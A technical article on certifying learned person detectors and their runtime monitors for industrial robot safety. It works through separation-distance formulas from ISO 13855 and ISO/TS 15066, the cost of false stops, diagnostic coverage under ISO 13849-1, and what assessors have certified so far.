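The detector and the monitor both fail in 1 encounter in 200, about 21 times as often as multiplying their separate failure rates predicts. The monitor detects 98% of all people but only 58% of those the detector misses. In this example, the two fail independently within each kind of encounter, so the whole effect occurs because the same encounters are hard for both.

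The most obvious shared cause of failure is a poor image, for example from glare or a dirty lens. Even the separate vision network in Zimmermann and colleagues' monitor receives the same image as the detector.

Many monitors also share the detector's backbone, the layers that turn pixels into features. If those layers produce the same features for the brown coat as for a pallet, a monitor that uses only those features cannot distinguish the two either.

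Separate networks can still share their training data. If both learned from photographs with almost no fire protection suits, both are likely to fail on people wearing them. This could explain why a second person detector caught so few misses in the Munich test of body-part checks. The part detectors did better, which suggests that training on a different task helps even when the pictures are similar.

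Shared labelling rules are harder to notice. Suppose labellers leave out anyone who is more than 80% hidden. The detector and the monitor will both learn to ignore such people. If the test set is labelled by the same rule, the measured coverage will leave out any failure to detect them.

The kind of diversity that TR 5469 recommends can reduce these overlaps, but designers cannot assume that it eliminates them. They can measure what remains by running the detector and the monitor on the same recordings and counting the people both miss. Nagao and Machida do this object by object for several detectors, without first choosing a voting rule. The share of results that at least one detector gets right is an upper limit for every voting rule, and the share that all of them get right is a lower limit. If the two limits are close, the detectors mostly fail on the same objects, and changing the voting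 rule will achieve little.

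## Monitor delay, safe states and false stops

A monitor can detect every miss and still fail to protect people if the arm stops too late. A worker walking at 1,600 mm/s covers 160 mm in a tenth of a second, so any delay increases the clear floor space needed around the robot. Stopping the arm too often slows production and gives people a reason to switch the monitor off.

### From exposure to standstill

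When a worker steps into view, the camera exposes an image and sends it to the computer. The detector processes the image, the monitor checks the result, and a controller decides whether to stop the robot. A stop command then has to reach the robot, and the arm has to brake.

*Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) lists the delays in such a chain at Siemens, where a light curtain guards a humanoid robot that moves small cubes along a conveyor. The figures combine data-sheet values, settings and measurements. The last column shows how far a person walks during the longest delay.

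| Stage | Delay | Distance walked |
|---|---|---|
| Light curtain reacts | 11 ms | 18 mm |
| Safety input reads the signal | 4–10 ms | 16 mm |
| Safety controller runs its program | 15–40 ms | 64 mm |
| Wireless message arrives | 30–39 ms, at most 192 ms | 307 mm |
| Robot's computer receives the command | 5–20 ms | 32 mm |
| Robot comes to a standstill | 0.3–1.0 s | 1,600 mm |

Ding and colleagues put the worst case at about 1.1 seconds, which is consistent with the ordinary wireless delay. But the watchdog timer can take up to 192 milliseconds to stop the robot when no valid message arrives. With a wireless delay that long, the longest delays add up to 1.27 seconds, during which a person could walk 2.04 metres.

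A camera with a neural network is usually slower than a light curtain. Bricher and Müller (2025), in *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework*, measured the delay of a camera system by flashing a light bulb in its view and timing how long the robot took to slow down. The delay was longest when the bulb flashed just after the camera had captured an image, because the system had to finish processing that image before it could start on one that showed the flash.

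If a computer handles one image at a time, the longest delay is therefore almost twice the processing time. The table lists this delay for the speeds Hofstätter measured on a server processor.

| Version of the detector | Time per image | Longest delay | Distance walked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain score | 48 ms | 95 ms | 152 mm |
| Evidential | 53 ms | 105 ms | 168 mm |
| Three-head ensemble | 63 ms | 125 ms | 200 mm |
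| Monte Carlo dropout, 15 runs | 143 ms | 286 ms | 457 mm |

Dropout would need about 30 cm more clearance than the plain score in every direction from which people approach. A graphics processor reduces the difference. In tests by Yang and colleagues, an ensemble of five added 42 ms per image and parallel dropout added only 7 ms. A person would walk 6.7 cm and 1.1 cm in those times, respectively.

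### Separation distances

Designers convert the response time into a distance using ISO 13855, whose third edition appeared on 21 November 2024, according to SICK's *From theory to safe implementation* (2025). Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards* gives the new formula:

S = (K × T) + DDS + Z

S is the separation distance between the detection zone and the hazard. K is the approach speed, 1,600 mm/s for walking and 2,000 mm/s for arms and hands. T is the overall system response time, and a designer who measures it must use the highest of ten results. DDS is the distance a body part can move past the safeguard before the safeguard reacts. Z covers additional factors such as measurement uncertainty.

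The standard applies to people aged 14 and over and does not consider running, jumping or falling. ISO defines T as the time from the actuation of the sensing function to the intended risk reduction. If the detector misses somebody at the edge of the zone, the sensing function is not actuated and the person keeps walking, so T has to include all the time from the miss until the monitor raises its alarm.

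The formula above treats the hazard as fixed. For a moving robot arm, ISO/TS 15066 describes speed and separation monitoring, in which the robot slows or stops to keep a minimum distance from people. Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency*, set out its formula:

Sp = Sh + Sr + Ss + C + Zd + Zr

Sh is the distance the person covers while the robot reacts and stops. Sr is the distance the robot covers while it reacts, and Ss is the distance it covers while it stops. C is the intrusion distance, the older name for DDS. Zd and Zr are the uncertainties in the positions of the person and the robot.

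*LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance* groups these terms by time, which makes the cost of a delay easier to see. For a robot that brakes evenly:

Sp = (vr + vh) × (tsensor + tcontrol) + (vr/2 + vh) × tstop + C + Zd + Zr

Here vr and vh are the speeds of the robot and the person towards each other. During each extra second of sensing, the gap between them closes at the combined speed vr + vh.

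For example, a robot cell might take 0.2 seconds from image to braking and 0.5 seconds to brake, with a reaching distance of 850 mm and an uncertainty of 100 mm. ISO 13855 gives 1,600 × 0.7 + 950, or 2,070 mm. If the arm is moving towards the person at 1 metre per second, it travels 200 mm before braking and 250 mm while braking, so Sp is 2,520 mm. The 2024 edition of ISO 13855 has a similar term for mobile machinery, and gives the same 2,520 mm for a driverless cart with the same speed and times.

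Fast sensors allow much shorter distances. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) calculates 236 mm for an arm that moves at 5 metres per second, reacts in 4 milliseconds and stops in 100. This figure excludes the intrusion distance and the uncertainty in the person's position, which depend on the sensor.

A designer also has to check which edition applies. ISO's *Robotics* (2025), the current edition of ISO 10218-2, incorporates most of ISO/TS 15066 and puts the separation distance for speed and separation monitoring in Annex L. The annex is normative, so a builder who claims compliance has to follow it where it applies. The 2011 edition did not address collaborative robots, and ISO/TS 15066 filled that gap from 2016 (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026, *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*).

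ISO 10218-2 still cites the 2010 edition of ISO 13855, and under its rule for dated references, only that edition applies. The 2010 formula is S = (K × T) + C, without a separate Z term. A builder who follows ISO 10218-2 may therefore calculate a shorter distance than the 2024 edition requires. Calculating both distances and using the longer one avoids the problem.

### Waiting for more images

Under the nine-image rule that Kurzidem and colleagues considered, the arm can brake after the first detection, so the rule does not delay every stop. But the designer has to leave enough distance for a person whom the detector finds only in the last of the nine images. At 30 images a second, nine images take 0.3 seconds and add 480 mm to that distance. At 10 images a second, they take 0.9 seconds and add 1,440 mm.

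Engineers may also run a heavy monitor on only every fifth image to save computing power. At 10 images a second, a worker who enters just after a checked image may go unchecked for 0.5 seconds and cover 800 mm. At 30 images a second, this falls to 0.17 seconds and 267 mm. The monitor's running time adds to this delay. A monitor that needs 0.4 seconds per image could keep up with every fifth image at the slower rate, but the total delay would be 0.9 seconds, the same as waiting for all nine images.

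The next table adds each wait to the example cell. The running time of the monitor is not included.

| What the system waits for | Longest wait | ISO 13855 distance | Distance if the arm approaches at 1 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 s | 2,070 mm | 2,520 mm |
| Next image, at 10 a second | 0.1 s | 2,230 mm | 2,780 mm |
| Nine images, at 30 a second | 0.3 s | 2,550 mm | 3,300 mm |
| Next fifth image, at 10 a second | 0.5 s | 2,870 mm | 3,820 mm |
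| Nine images, at 10 a second | 0.9 s | 3,510 mm | 4,860 mm |

Checking every fifth image also lets a miss of up to four images begin and end between two checks. At 10 images a second, such a miss lasts less than half a second and is among the less dangerous ones, so the added distance is usually the bigger drawback.

### How often a test has to run

The Category 2 rule of thumb of 100 tests per demand works well for hardware. At ten entries an hour, a test runs every 3.6 seconds. If a camera fails at a random moment, the next test comes 1.8 seconds later on average, and the chance that somebody enters before then is about 0.5%.

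A monitor for missed people that checked one image every 3.6 seconds would also meet the rule, but a worker could walk 5.8 metres between checks. Monitors for missed people therefore have to rely on the exception for tests that run at each demand and stop the machine in time.

The exception gives the monitor a time budget. The fault reaction time is the time from the alarm to the safe state. Together with the earlier delays, it has to fit into the time the person needs to reach the hazard:

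wait for an image + detection and monitoring + fault reaction time ≤ (S − DDS − Z) / K

Suppose the zone in the example cell begins 3 metres from the hazard, and the arm works in a fixed place. The right side is 2,050 / 1,600, or 1.28 seconds. Braking and the other fixed delays take 0.7 seconds, which leaves 0.58 seconds for the monitor to wait for the next image it checks and compute its answer. At 10 images a second, it has 0.48 seconds for the computation if it checks every image, but only 0.08 seconds if it checks every fifth.

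The robot should also stop if the monitor's answer does not arrive in time, since a crashed monitor cannot raise an alarm. Ding and colleagues tested the same principle by interrupting their wireless link in four ways, three times each. The robot came to a balanced standstill within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds every time.

For hardware, the new technical report ISO/TR 13849-3 uses Markov models to calculate failure rates. These models describe how a system moves between working, failed and detected states. According to ISO, designers can use the report to customise diagnostic intervals where the tables in Part 1 are too coarse. The models assume constant transition rates, and users have to check whether this holds for their system, according to *ISO/DTR 13849-3*, iTeh Standards' summary of the draft. It would not hold for a detector that misses few people in a normal week and many in a maintenance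 week.

### Stopping, slowing and other responses

A protective stop is the simplest response to an alarm. It does not require the monitor to locate the missed person, but it halts production. In the humanoid cell, an operator has to clear the intrusion and confirm the restart by hand. This step prevents the robot from moving again when an alarm ends too early, but it makes every false stop longer.

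Slowing the robot down delays work less if the controller knows where people are. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes a gradual version of the three-zone response, in which the speed falls evenly from the edge of the outer warning field to zero at the edge of the protective field. If the protective field ends at 1 metre and the warning field at 3 metres, the robot runs at half speed when a person is 2 metres away.

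The ramp needs a measured distance, which a detector cannot supply for a person it has missed. Many monitors flag only the image as a whole, without locating the problem. The controller then has to allow for the missed person being anywhere in the area the detector is meant to cover, perhaps right beside the arm, so a moderate reduction in speed would not be enough.

A slow monitor also reduces the speed the arm can keep when nothing is wrong. Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, give the usual speed limit for a robot that moves towards a person at distance d:

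vmax = √(vh² + (aT)² + 2a(d − C)) − aT − vh

In this formula, a is the robot's braking deceleration (2.5 m/s² in their settings), T its reaction time (0.15 seconds) and C the minimum distance that must remain (0.25 metres). The person's speed is set to 1.6 m/s. At a distance of 2 metres, the arm may move at up to 1.41 m/s. An extra 0.3 seconds of reaction time lowers this limit to 0.82 m/s, and an extra 0.9 seconds lowers it to 0.04 m/s.

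Even without a slow monitor, the limit can greatly reduce a robot arm's output. Parma and colleagues simulated an arm working near a moving person for 15,000 seconds, about four hours. When the arm stayed on its path and obeyed the limit, it averaged 15% of its planned speed and finished 41 laps. A controller that could also steer the arm around the person finished 994 laps, but the arm strayed far from the planned path.

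Bricher and Müller use a reduced speed as the safe state instead of a stop, so they leave the stopping distance Ss out of their calculation. When somebody comes close, their robot slows to a speed at which a collision should stay within the force and pressure limits for the nearest body part. Cycle times were up to 15% shorter than with conventional safety technology. They describe the system as a feasibility study, and it suits only robots and tools that can touch a person without injuring them.

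The controller can also enlarge the protected zone when the monitor reports poor conditions. This helps if the detector finds workers late or puts them in the wrong place, but not if it never finds them. Around a fixed hazard, an extra 0.3 seconds of delay would justify another 480 mm of zone, as would 480 mm of position error.

A simpler sensor, such as a laser scanner that reacts to any object, can protect that worker. Himmelsbach and colleagues propose a smaller separation distance for carts than for people, because hitting a cart risks only money. During an alarm, the controller could treat every object as a person and use the larger distance. The arm would keep working while the area is empty, and carts would cause extra stops only until the alarm ends. The scanner has to run all the time, however, because starting it after the alarm would add another delay.

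This makes the handover attractive for the Munich cell but weakens the case for giving the monitor much credit. If the scanner can protect people whenever the monitor triggers the handover, a designer could have the scanner guard the innermost zone permanently and use the detector only farther out.

### When stopping is dangerous

Removing power from most fixed arms is safe because brakes hold the arm in place, but a walking humanoid that loses power falls over. Ding and colleagues call this the fail-passive gap: machinery standards assume that a machine without power is harmless, but a humanoid's safe state is a balanced standstill, which needs power, computing and a working balance program.

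The robot also cannot brake as hard as possible, because that can topple it. If the stop command arrives while one foot is in the air, the robot usually has to finish the step before it can stand still. The light curtain and safety controller belong to classes of equipment that can reach PL e, but nobody has established a dangerous failure rate for the balance program, so even a monitor with perfect coverage would trigger an unrated reaction.

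Vehicles raise similar problems, since needless braking on a road can cause a crash and an air taxi cannot simply stop in the air. Even a fixed robot arm can hurt someone by stopping, for example if it holds its position while pinning a worker against a table. ISO 10218-2 has clauses on loss of power and on moving a robot without drive power. The designer has to choose the safe state before calculating a monitor's benefit, because each false alarm exposes people to the hazards of the response.

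### The arithmetic of false stops

At 10 images a second, a monitor that flags 5% of normal images raises a false alarm every two seconds on average. An eight-hour shift at this speed contains 288,000 images. If the designer accepts one false stop per shift and alarms are independent, the monitor may flag only 1 in 288,000 normal images, or about 3.5 per million. At 30 images a second, the limit falls to about 1.2 per million. Many published monitors were tested on a few thousand images, which is far too few to show a rate this low. Three full shifts without a false alarm would show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one per shift, provided the shifts are typical.

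In practice, alarms tend to come in bursts. If glare from a window triggers the monitor for five seconds, it produces 50 flagged images but only one stop. One such burst per shift corresponds to about 174 flagged images per million, so the tolerable rate per image can be much higher than 3.5 per million. Designers should therefore count stops per shift. An alarm also causes no extra stop if the arm has already stopped because the detector found somebody.

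A common remedy is to stop only after several alarms in a row. With a 5% false-alarm rate and independent images, four consecutive alarms would occur about 1.7 times per shift, and five about once in 12 shifts. Waiting for the fifth alarm takes 0.4 seconds longer than reacting to the first, which adds 640 mm to the separation distance. Like the nine-image rule, this calculation assumes that images are independent. New lamps or an unfamiliar pallet can trigger the monitor in every image, and waiting for five images will not prevent that stop.

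### Nuisance stops and bypassed safeguards

People sometimes defeat safety devices that interrupt their work. Pilz, a maker of safety equipment, warns in *Functional safety* that the incentive to tamper rises if designers ignore productivity. ISO's comparison of editions shows that the 2023 edition of ISO 13849-1 added a clause titled "Minimizing motivation to defeat safety functions". Neither source measures how many workers bypass a device after a given number of false stops.

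There is even less direct evidence for learned monitors. Ding and colleagues included nuisance stops in their test plan but left the rate to a follow-up study, and their light curtain is much simpler than a neural network. In simulations by Guerin and colleagues, the monitor reduced the car's availability by 80%, but the simulations had no operator who might switch the monitor off.

Bypassing a monitor reduces its coverage in proportion to the share of misses that occur while it is off. If a monitor catches 90% of misses when it is running, but 20% of all misses happen while it is disabled, its effective coverage is 72%. The percentage loss in coverage can exceed the percentage of working time the monitor is off. Workers are most likely to disable a monitor when it raises many alarms, for example during maintenance or in bad light, and the detector may also miss more people then. A controller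 can record each override and its duration, which would let the factory measure this loss.

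## What credit a measured monitor could earn

A designer can calculate how often the detector can miss people while the detector and monitor together stay within the limit for a given performance level (PL). The calculation assumes that the factory has measured the monitor's coverage, the alarms come in time and nobody switches the monitor off.

### How many people the detector may miss

Let p be the chance that the detector misses a person for a whole encounter, and c the monitor coverage. With ten encounters an hour:

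unprotected encounters per hour = 10 × p × (1 − c)

PL d allows fewer than 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour. If every unprotected encounter counts as one dangerous failure, p × (1 − c) must be below 10⁻⁷. The table gives the highest permitted value of p, with PL b for comparison.

| Monitor coverage | Misses allowed for PL b | Misses allowed for PL d |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10 million |
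| 60% | 1 in 400,000 | 1 in 4 million |
| 67% | 1 in 330,000 | 1 in 3.3 million |
| 90% | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| 99% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 99.9% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

A coverage of 67%, the lower limit for Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction on ordinary photographs, relaxes the requirement on the detector only threefold. The example detector misses 1% of people throughout their approach, so the monitor would need 99.99% coverage for PL b and 99.999% for PL d.

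The calculation assumes that c was measured on this detector's own misses, under the site's mix of conditions. It also allocates the whole hourly limit to missed detections of people, although the limit applies to the complete safety function. If the camera, controller and motor switch together fail dangerously at 5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, the permitted values of p for PL d halve.

Treating every unprotected encounter as dangerous is cautious, because some workers will notice the arm and step back. However, designers should hesitate to subtract those encounters from the miss rate, because that would count the workers' chance of escape twice. The risk graph in Annex A of ISO 13849-1, which helps designers choose the required PL, already includes how often people are exposed and whether they can avoid the hazard.

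Splitting the claim between a detector and a monitor makes it no easier to prove. To show 99% coverage with 95% confidence, the monitor has to catch 299 detector misses in a row. A detector that misses one person in 100,000 needs about 30 million encounters to produce that many misses, which takes 341 years at ten encounters an hour. Showing that the complete system has fewer than 10⁻⁶ unprotected encounters per hour takes just as long, provided none occurs during the test. Five hundred similar cells could collect the data in about eight months, and staged encounters could shorten that further if the designer can justify the mix of encounters.

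### An hourly rate meant for hardware

The main objection to this calculation is that the hourly limit was designed for parts that break. If twice as many people visit the cell, the camera's failure rate stays the same but the number of unprotected encounters doubles. The natural measure for a detector is its probability of failure per encounter. IEC 61508 has a similar measure, the probability of failure on demand, but uses it for functions needed no more than about once a year. ISO 13849-1 excludes such low-demand functions (ISO, 2023), so it sets no limit on failures per encounter.

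However, the standard's introduction lists software structure, the design process, environmental conditions and operating procedures, along with hardware, among the factors that affect how often dangerous failures occur. IFA's *SISTEMA 3.0* explains that the 2023 edition also redefined the hourly figure from a probability to an average frequency. (IFA is the German accident insurers' institute for occupational safety, and SISTEMA is its program for calculating PLs.) An average frequency can describe any countable event.

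Neither point gives a rule for adding missed people to hardware failures, and the dispute over random and systematic failures remains unresolved. The calculation is therefore more useful for rejecting a design than for approving one. If a detector and monitor leave one unprotected encounter every ten hours, the cell is unsafe whether the misses are classed as random or systematic. A detector and monitor that meet the limit must still satisfy the standard's other requirements for PL d.

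### How DC combines with architecture and reliability

ISO 13849-1 sorts control systems into five categories according to their structure and their behaviour when something fails.

| Category | Structure | Minimum DC | Highest PL |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | One channel | None | b |
| 1 | One channel made of well-tried components | None | c |
| 2 | One channel with separate test equipment | 60% | d |
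| 3 | Usually two channels, so that one fault does not disable the safety function | 60% | e |
| 4 | As Category 3, but undetected faults may also accumulate without disabling it | 99% | e |

A detector's computer cannot qualify for Category 1, because complex components do not count as well-tried. In Category 2, the input, logic and output each need diagnostic coverage of at least 60%, according to IFA. Excellent monitoring of the detector therefore cannot make up for a motor switch that the system does not test.

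exida's *EC Type-Examination Certificate* (2026) for Sonair's ADAR illustrates the calculation. ADAR is an ultrasonic sensor that detects people, body parts and other objects above a certain size. It is a Category 2 device rated PL d. Per billion hours, its self-tests detect 2,801 dangerous failures and leave 150 undetected, so its DC is 2,801 / 2,951, or 95%. The next table keeps the sensor's dangerous failure rate and changes only the DC.

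| DC | Undetected dangerous failures per hour | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ | Range for PL c |
| 95% (actual) | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ | Range for PL d |
| 99% | 3 × 10⁻⁸ | Range for PL e, but Category 2 ends at PL d |

Better self-tests could raise this sensor from PL c to PL d, but going higher would require a second channel. The rating also depends on how reliable the electronics are. If they failed ten times as often, the sensor would drop to the range for PL c even with its DC still at 95%.

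IEC 62061 similarly limits the SIL according to how many faults the structure can tolerate and its safe failure fraction, which is the share of all failures that are either safe or detected. A single channel normally needs a fraction of at least 90% for SIL 2. If false detections count as safe failures, a learned detector can appear to qualify for SIL 2 by making more of them. Suppose a detector misses 100 people and the monitor catches 60 of those misses. Adding 900 false detections raises the fraction from 60% to 96%, although the monitor still fails to catch 40 misses.

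Both standards give examples of tests for which designers can claim DC, though IEC 62061 added its own table only recently, according to Phoenix Contact's *EN IEC 62061 updated*. SISTEMA 3.0 no longer lets users define their own diagnostic measures. When it converts an older project that contains one, it moves the description to a documentation field and marks the DC value as a direct input. A designer who wanted credit for a learned monitor would also have to enter the DC value directly, and then persuade an assessor that it is right.

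### Who monitors the monitor

Diagnostic monitoring equipment belongs to the safety-related part of the control system, so it needs a failure rate too. In the Sonair sensor, the diagnostics account for 111 failures per billion hours, less than 4% of the sensor's dangerous failure rate. The simplified method for Category 2 would allow the test equipment a dangerous failure rate up to twice the sensor's. A monitor that runs a large neural network on its own graphics processor will use far more of this allowance.

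The monitor's software is harder to assess than its processor. The software clause of ISO 13849-1 covers programs that people write, so an assessor can apply it to the code that loads and runs a network. But following the clause does little to show that the trained weights will respond when the detector misses a worker.

A monitor can fail to protect a worker in two ways that need separate treatment. A working monitor will fail to flag some of the detector's misses, and 1 − c already includes these. A monitor can also crash, or keep returning "no alarm" because of corrupted memory, and then its coverage is zero until somebody notices. If this happens once in ten years on average and only a yearly inspection reveals it, the monitor will be out of action for about half a year in ten, or 5% of the time. A coverage of 99% then drops to about 94%, and unprotected encounters increase sixfold.

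A daily check would keep the coverage at almost 99%. The controller can run a conventional self-test by giving the monitor stored images, some of which must trigger an alarm and some of which must not. This detects a dead monitor within a day, but not one that works today and will fail to react to next winter's workwear.

If a third network watches the second, the third network's coverage must be measured too, using encounters in which both the detector and the monitor have failed. For a detector that misses one person in 100,000 and a monitor with 99% coverage, both fail once in ten million encounters, or about once in 114 years at ten encounters an hour. Nobody could collect enough of these cases to measure the third network's coverage. The chain has to end with something simple enough to test thoroughly, such as a watchdog timer, a known-answer check or a sensor that reacts to any object.

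### What assessors have certified

At least one camera sensor that uses AI to detect people has a functional safety certificate. In April 2025, the Czech company Invanta announced that its NeuraSafe sensor had met SIL 1 under EN 61508, the European edition of IEC 61508, and called it the first camera sensor of its kind in the world to do so (*Safer industry thanks to AI*, 2025). *NeuraSafe ochrání s pomocí AI životy na automatizovaných pracovištích*, an article in the trade paper Technický týdeník, attributes the certificate to TÜV. It describes a robot that slows when somebody enters an orange zone and stops when somebody enters a red one, much like the Munich cell.

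Neither account gives a DC value, a miss rate or how the assessor dealt with missed people. SIL 1 corresponds to fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour. If that limit included misses, a sensor without a monitor could miss at most one person in a million at ten encounters an hour. It is at least as likely that the limit covers only the electronics and that the assessor judged the network by other evidence, but the public statements do not settle this.

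The Sonair certificate is much more detailed, with separate rates for safe, dangerous and diagnostic failures, but it also gives no miss rate for people. It treats design errors separately, as a "systematic capability" suitable for SIL 2, which rests on the manufacturer's development process. Cameras can reach higher levels when their task is narrow. TÜV SÜD certified a Pilz camera system for press brakes, which bend sheet metal, to Category 4, PL e and SIL 3.

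No public certificate or assessor's statement from 2025 or 2026 appears to give a monitor diagnostic coverage credit for catching a learned detector's misses, so a designer who wants that credit has no precedent to show an assessor.

Assessors and committees are working on related questions. DGUV Test's *Principles for the testing of Person Detection Systems for Mobile Machinery* (2026) comes from a German test body's committee for the construction industry. IEC's *Varnost strojev* (2026), listed under its Slovenian title, is a draft that would turn IEC TS 62998-1, the specification for sensors that protect people, into a full standard. That standard may suit detectors better than DC does, because the existing specification emphasizes how dependably a sensor detects people and links its performance classes to PLs and SILs.

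In *Functional safety approval of an AI-based person-detecting safety product*, a bachelor's thesis supervised at the Swedish research institute RISE, Ericsson Klein and Alverstedt Karlsson (2026) built a network that decides whether a person may enter a hazardous area, and documented its development along the lines of ISO 13849-1. Its best version was 97% accurate in a confined setting with few people. The 3% error rate is 300,000 times the one in ten million in the PL d calculation, although not every error in their test was dangerous. They concluded that applying the standard directly was not enough and that the designer also needs controls on data, traceability and the range of inputs.

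### Using a monitor with less credit or none

A designer can claim DC for sensor faults and leave missed people out of the claim. The formula already fits the checks for electronic camera faults, so an assessor would recognise every step. But this credit covers only a tiny part of the risk when the detector misses 1% of people. It can also mislead a buyer, who may read "PL d" on a data sheet as a measure of how reliably the product finds people.

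A factory could also install the monitor as an additional measure without claiming a coverage figure for it. ISO 13849-1 applies where the risk assessment relies on a safety function, so a monitor that the assessment leaves out needs no PL. A monitor with 67% coverage would still stop the arm in two out of three encounters that the detector would otherwise miss, and the factory can have that protection now, before a formula for credit is agreed.

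The drawback is that the other safeguards have to reach the required PL alone, so the monitor replaces no hardware. The arrangement is also easy to undermine. If the owner later moves a fence closer because "the camera is watching", the cell's safety will depend on a monitor that nobody has shown to be good enough.

The monitor has more influence if its alarm hands control to a certified sensor that stops the arm for any object. Leuze's LBK radar system, which TÜV Italia certified to PL d and SIL 2, is one suitable sensor. But if the detector misses a person and the monitor raises no alarm, the certified sensor never gets control and can't protect that person, whatever its PL.

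It is safer to reverse the default, so that the certified sensor guards the cell all the time and the detector may only mute it (suspend it briefly so that a cart can pass). Detector errors then matter only while a cart is crossing. If one encounter in fifty coincides with a crossing, the limit for p × (1 − c) at PL d rises from one in ten million to one in 200,000. With 99% coverage, the detector may then miss up to one person in 2,000.

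A test lasting months could achieve that, but these may be the hardest encounters, since a cart can hide the person walking beside it. The muting decision is also safety-related. The LBK certificate lists a separate failure rate for muting, about 5 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, but that rate is for the radar system and cannot cover a network that mutes the radar at the wrong moment.

The detector and monitor can also help production without any safety role. A certified sensor guards the arm throughout, while the detector predicts who is coming and slows or reroutes the arm early, so the sensor has to stop it less often. This could help because, as Kurzidem and colleagues point out, conventional safeguards often restrict autonomous machines too much. If the detector misses a person, the sensor still stops the arm, and a few seconds of production are lost. EHS Today's *Why AI Should Never be Responsible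 for Warehouse Safety* (2026) rejects giving AI any responsibility for safety, but critics who hold that view should still accept this arrangement, since the certified sensor keeps that responsibility.

But the productivity gain is limited, because the certified sensor still stops the arm whenever a cart comes too close. A monitor also adds little here, since the designer no longer needs an alarm for each miss.

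Finally, the factory can run the detector and monitor alongside a certified sensor only to collect data. Whenever the sensor registers an object and the detector reports nothing, somebody checks the recording. This reveals silent misses without exposing anyone to them, and it produces the values of p and c that every other use depends on. If the detector misses nobody in 300,000 encounters, the data support a miss rate below one in 100,000. At ten encounters an hour, one cell would take about 3.4 years to record that many, and ten similar cells would take about four months.

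Such records might eventually count towards certification. The 2015 edition of ISO 13849-1 added a definition of "proven in use", and the IEC draft of IEC 61508-2 has requirements for the systematic integrity of elements that qualify as such. However, developers who retrain the detector on the misses they find have to start the record again. The recordings also show employees at work for months, so before the first camera runs, the factory has to decide who may see the footage.
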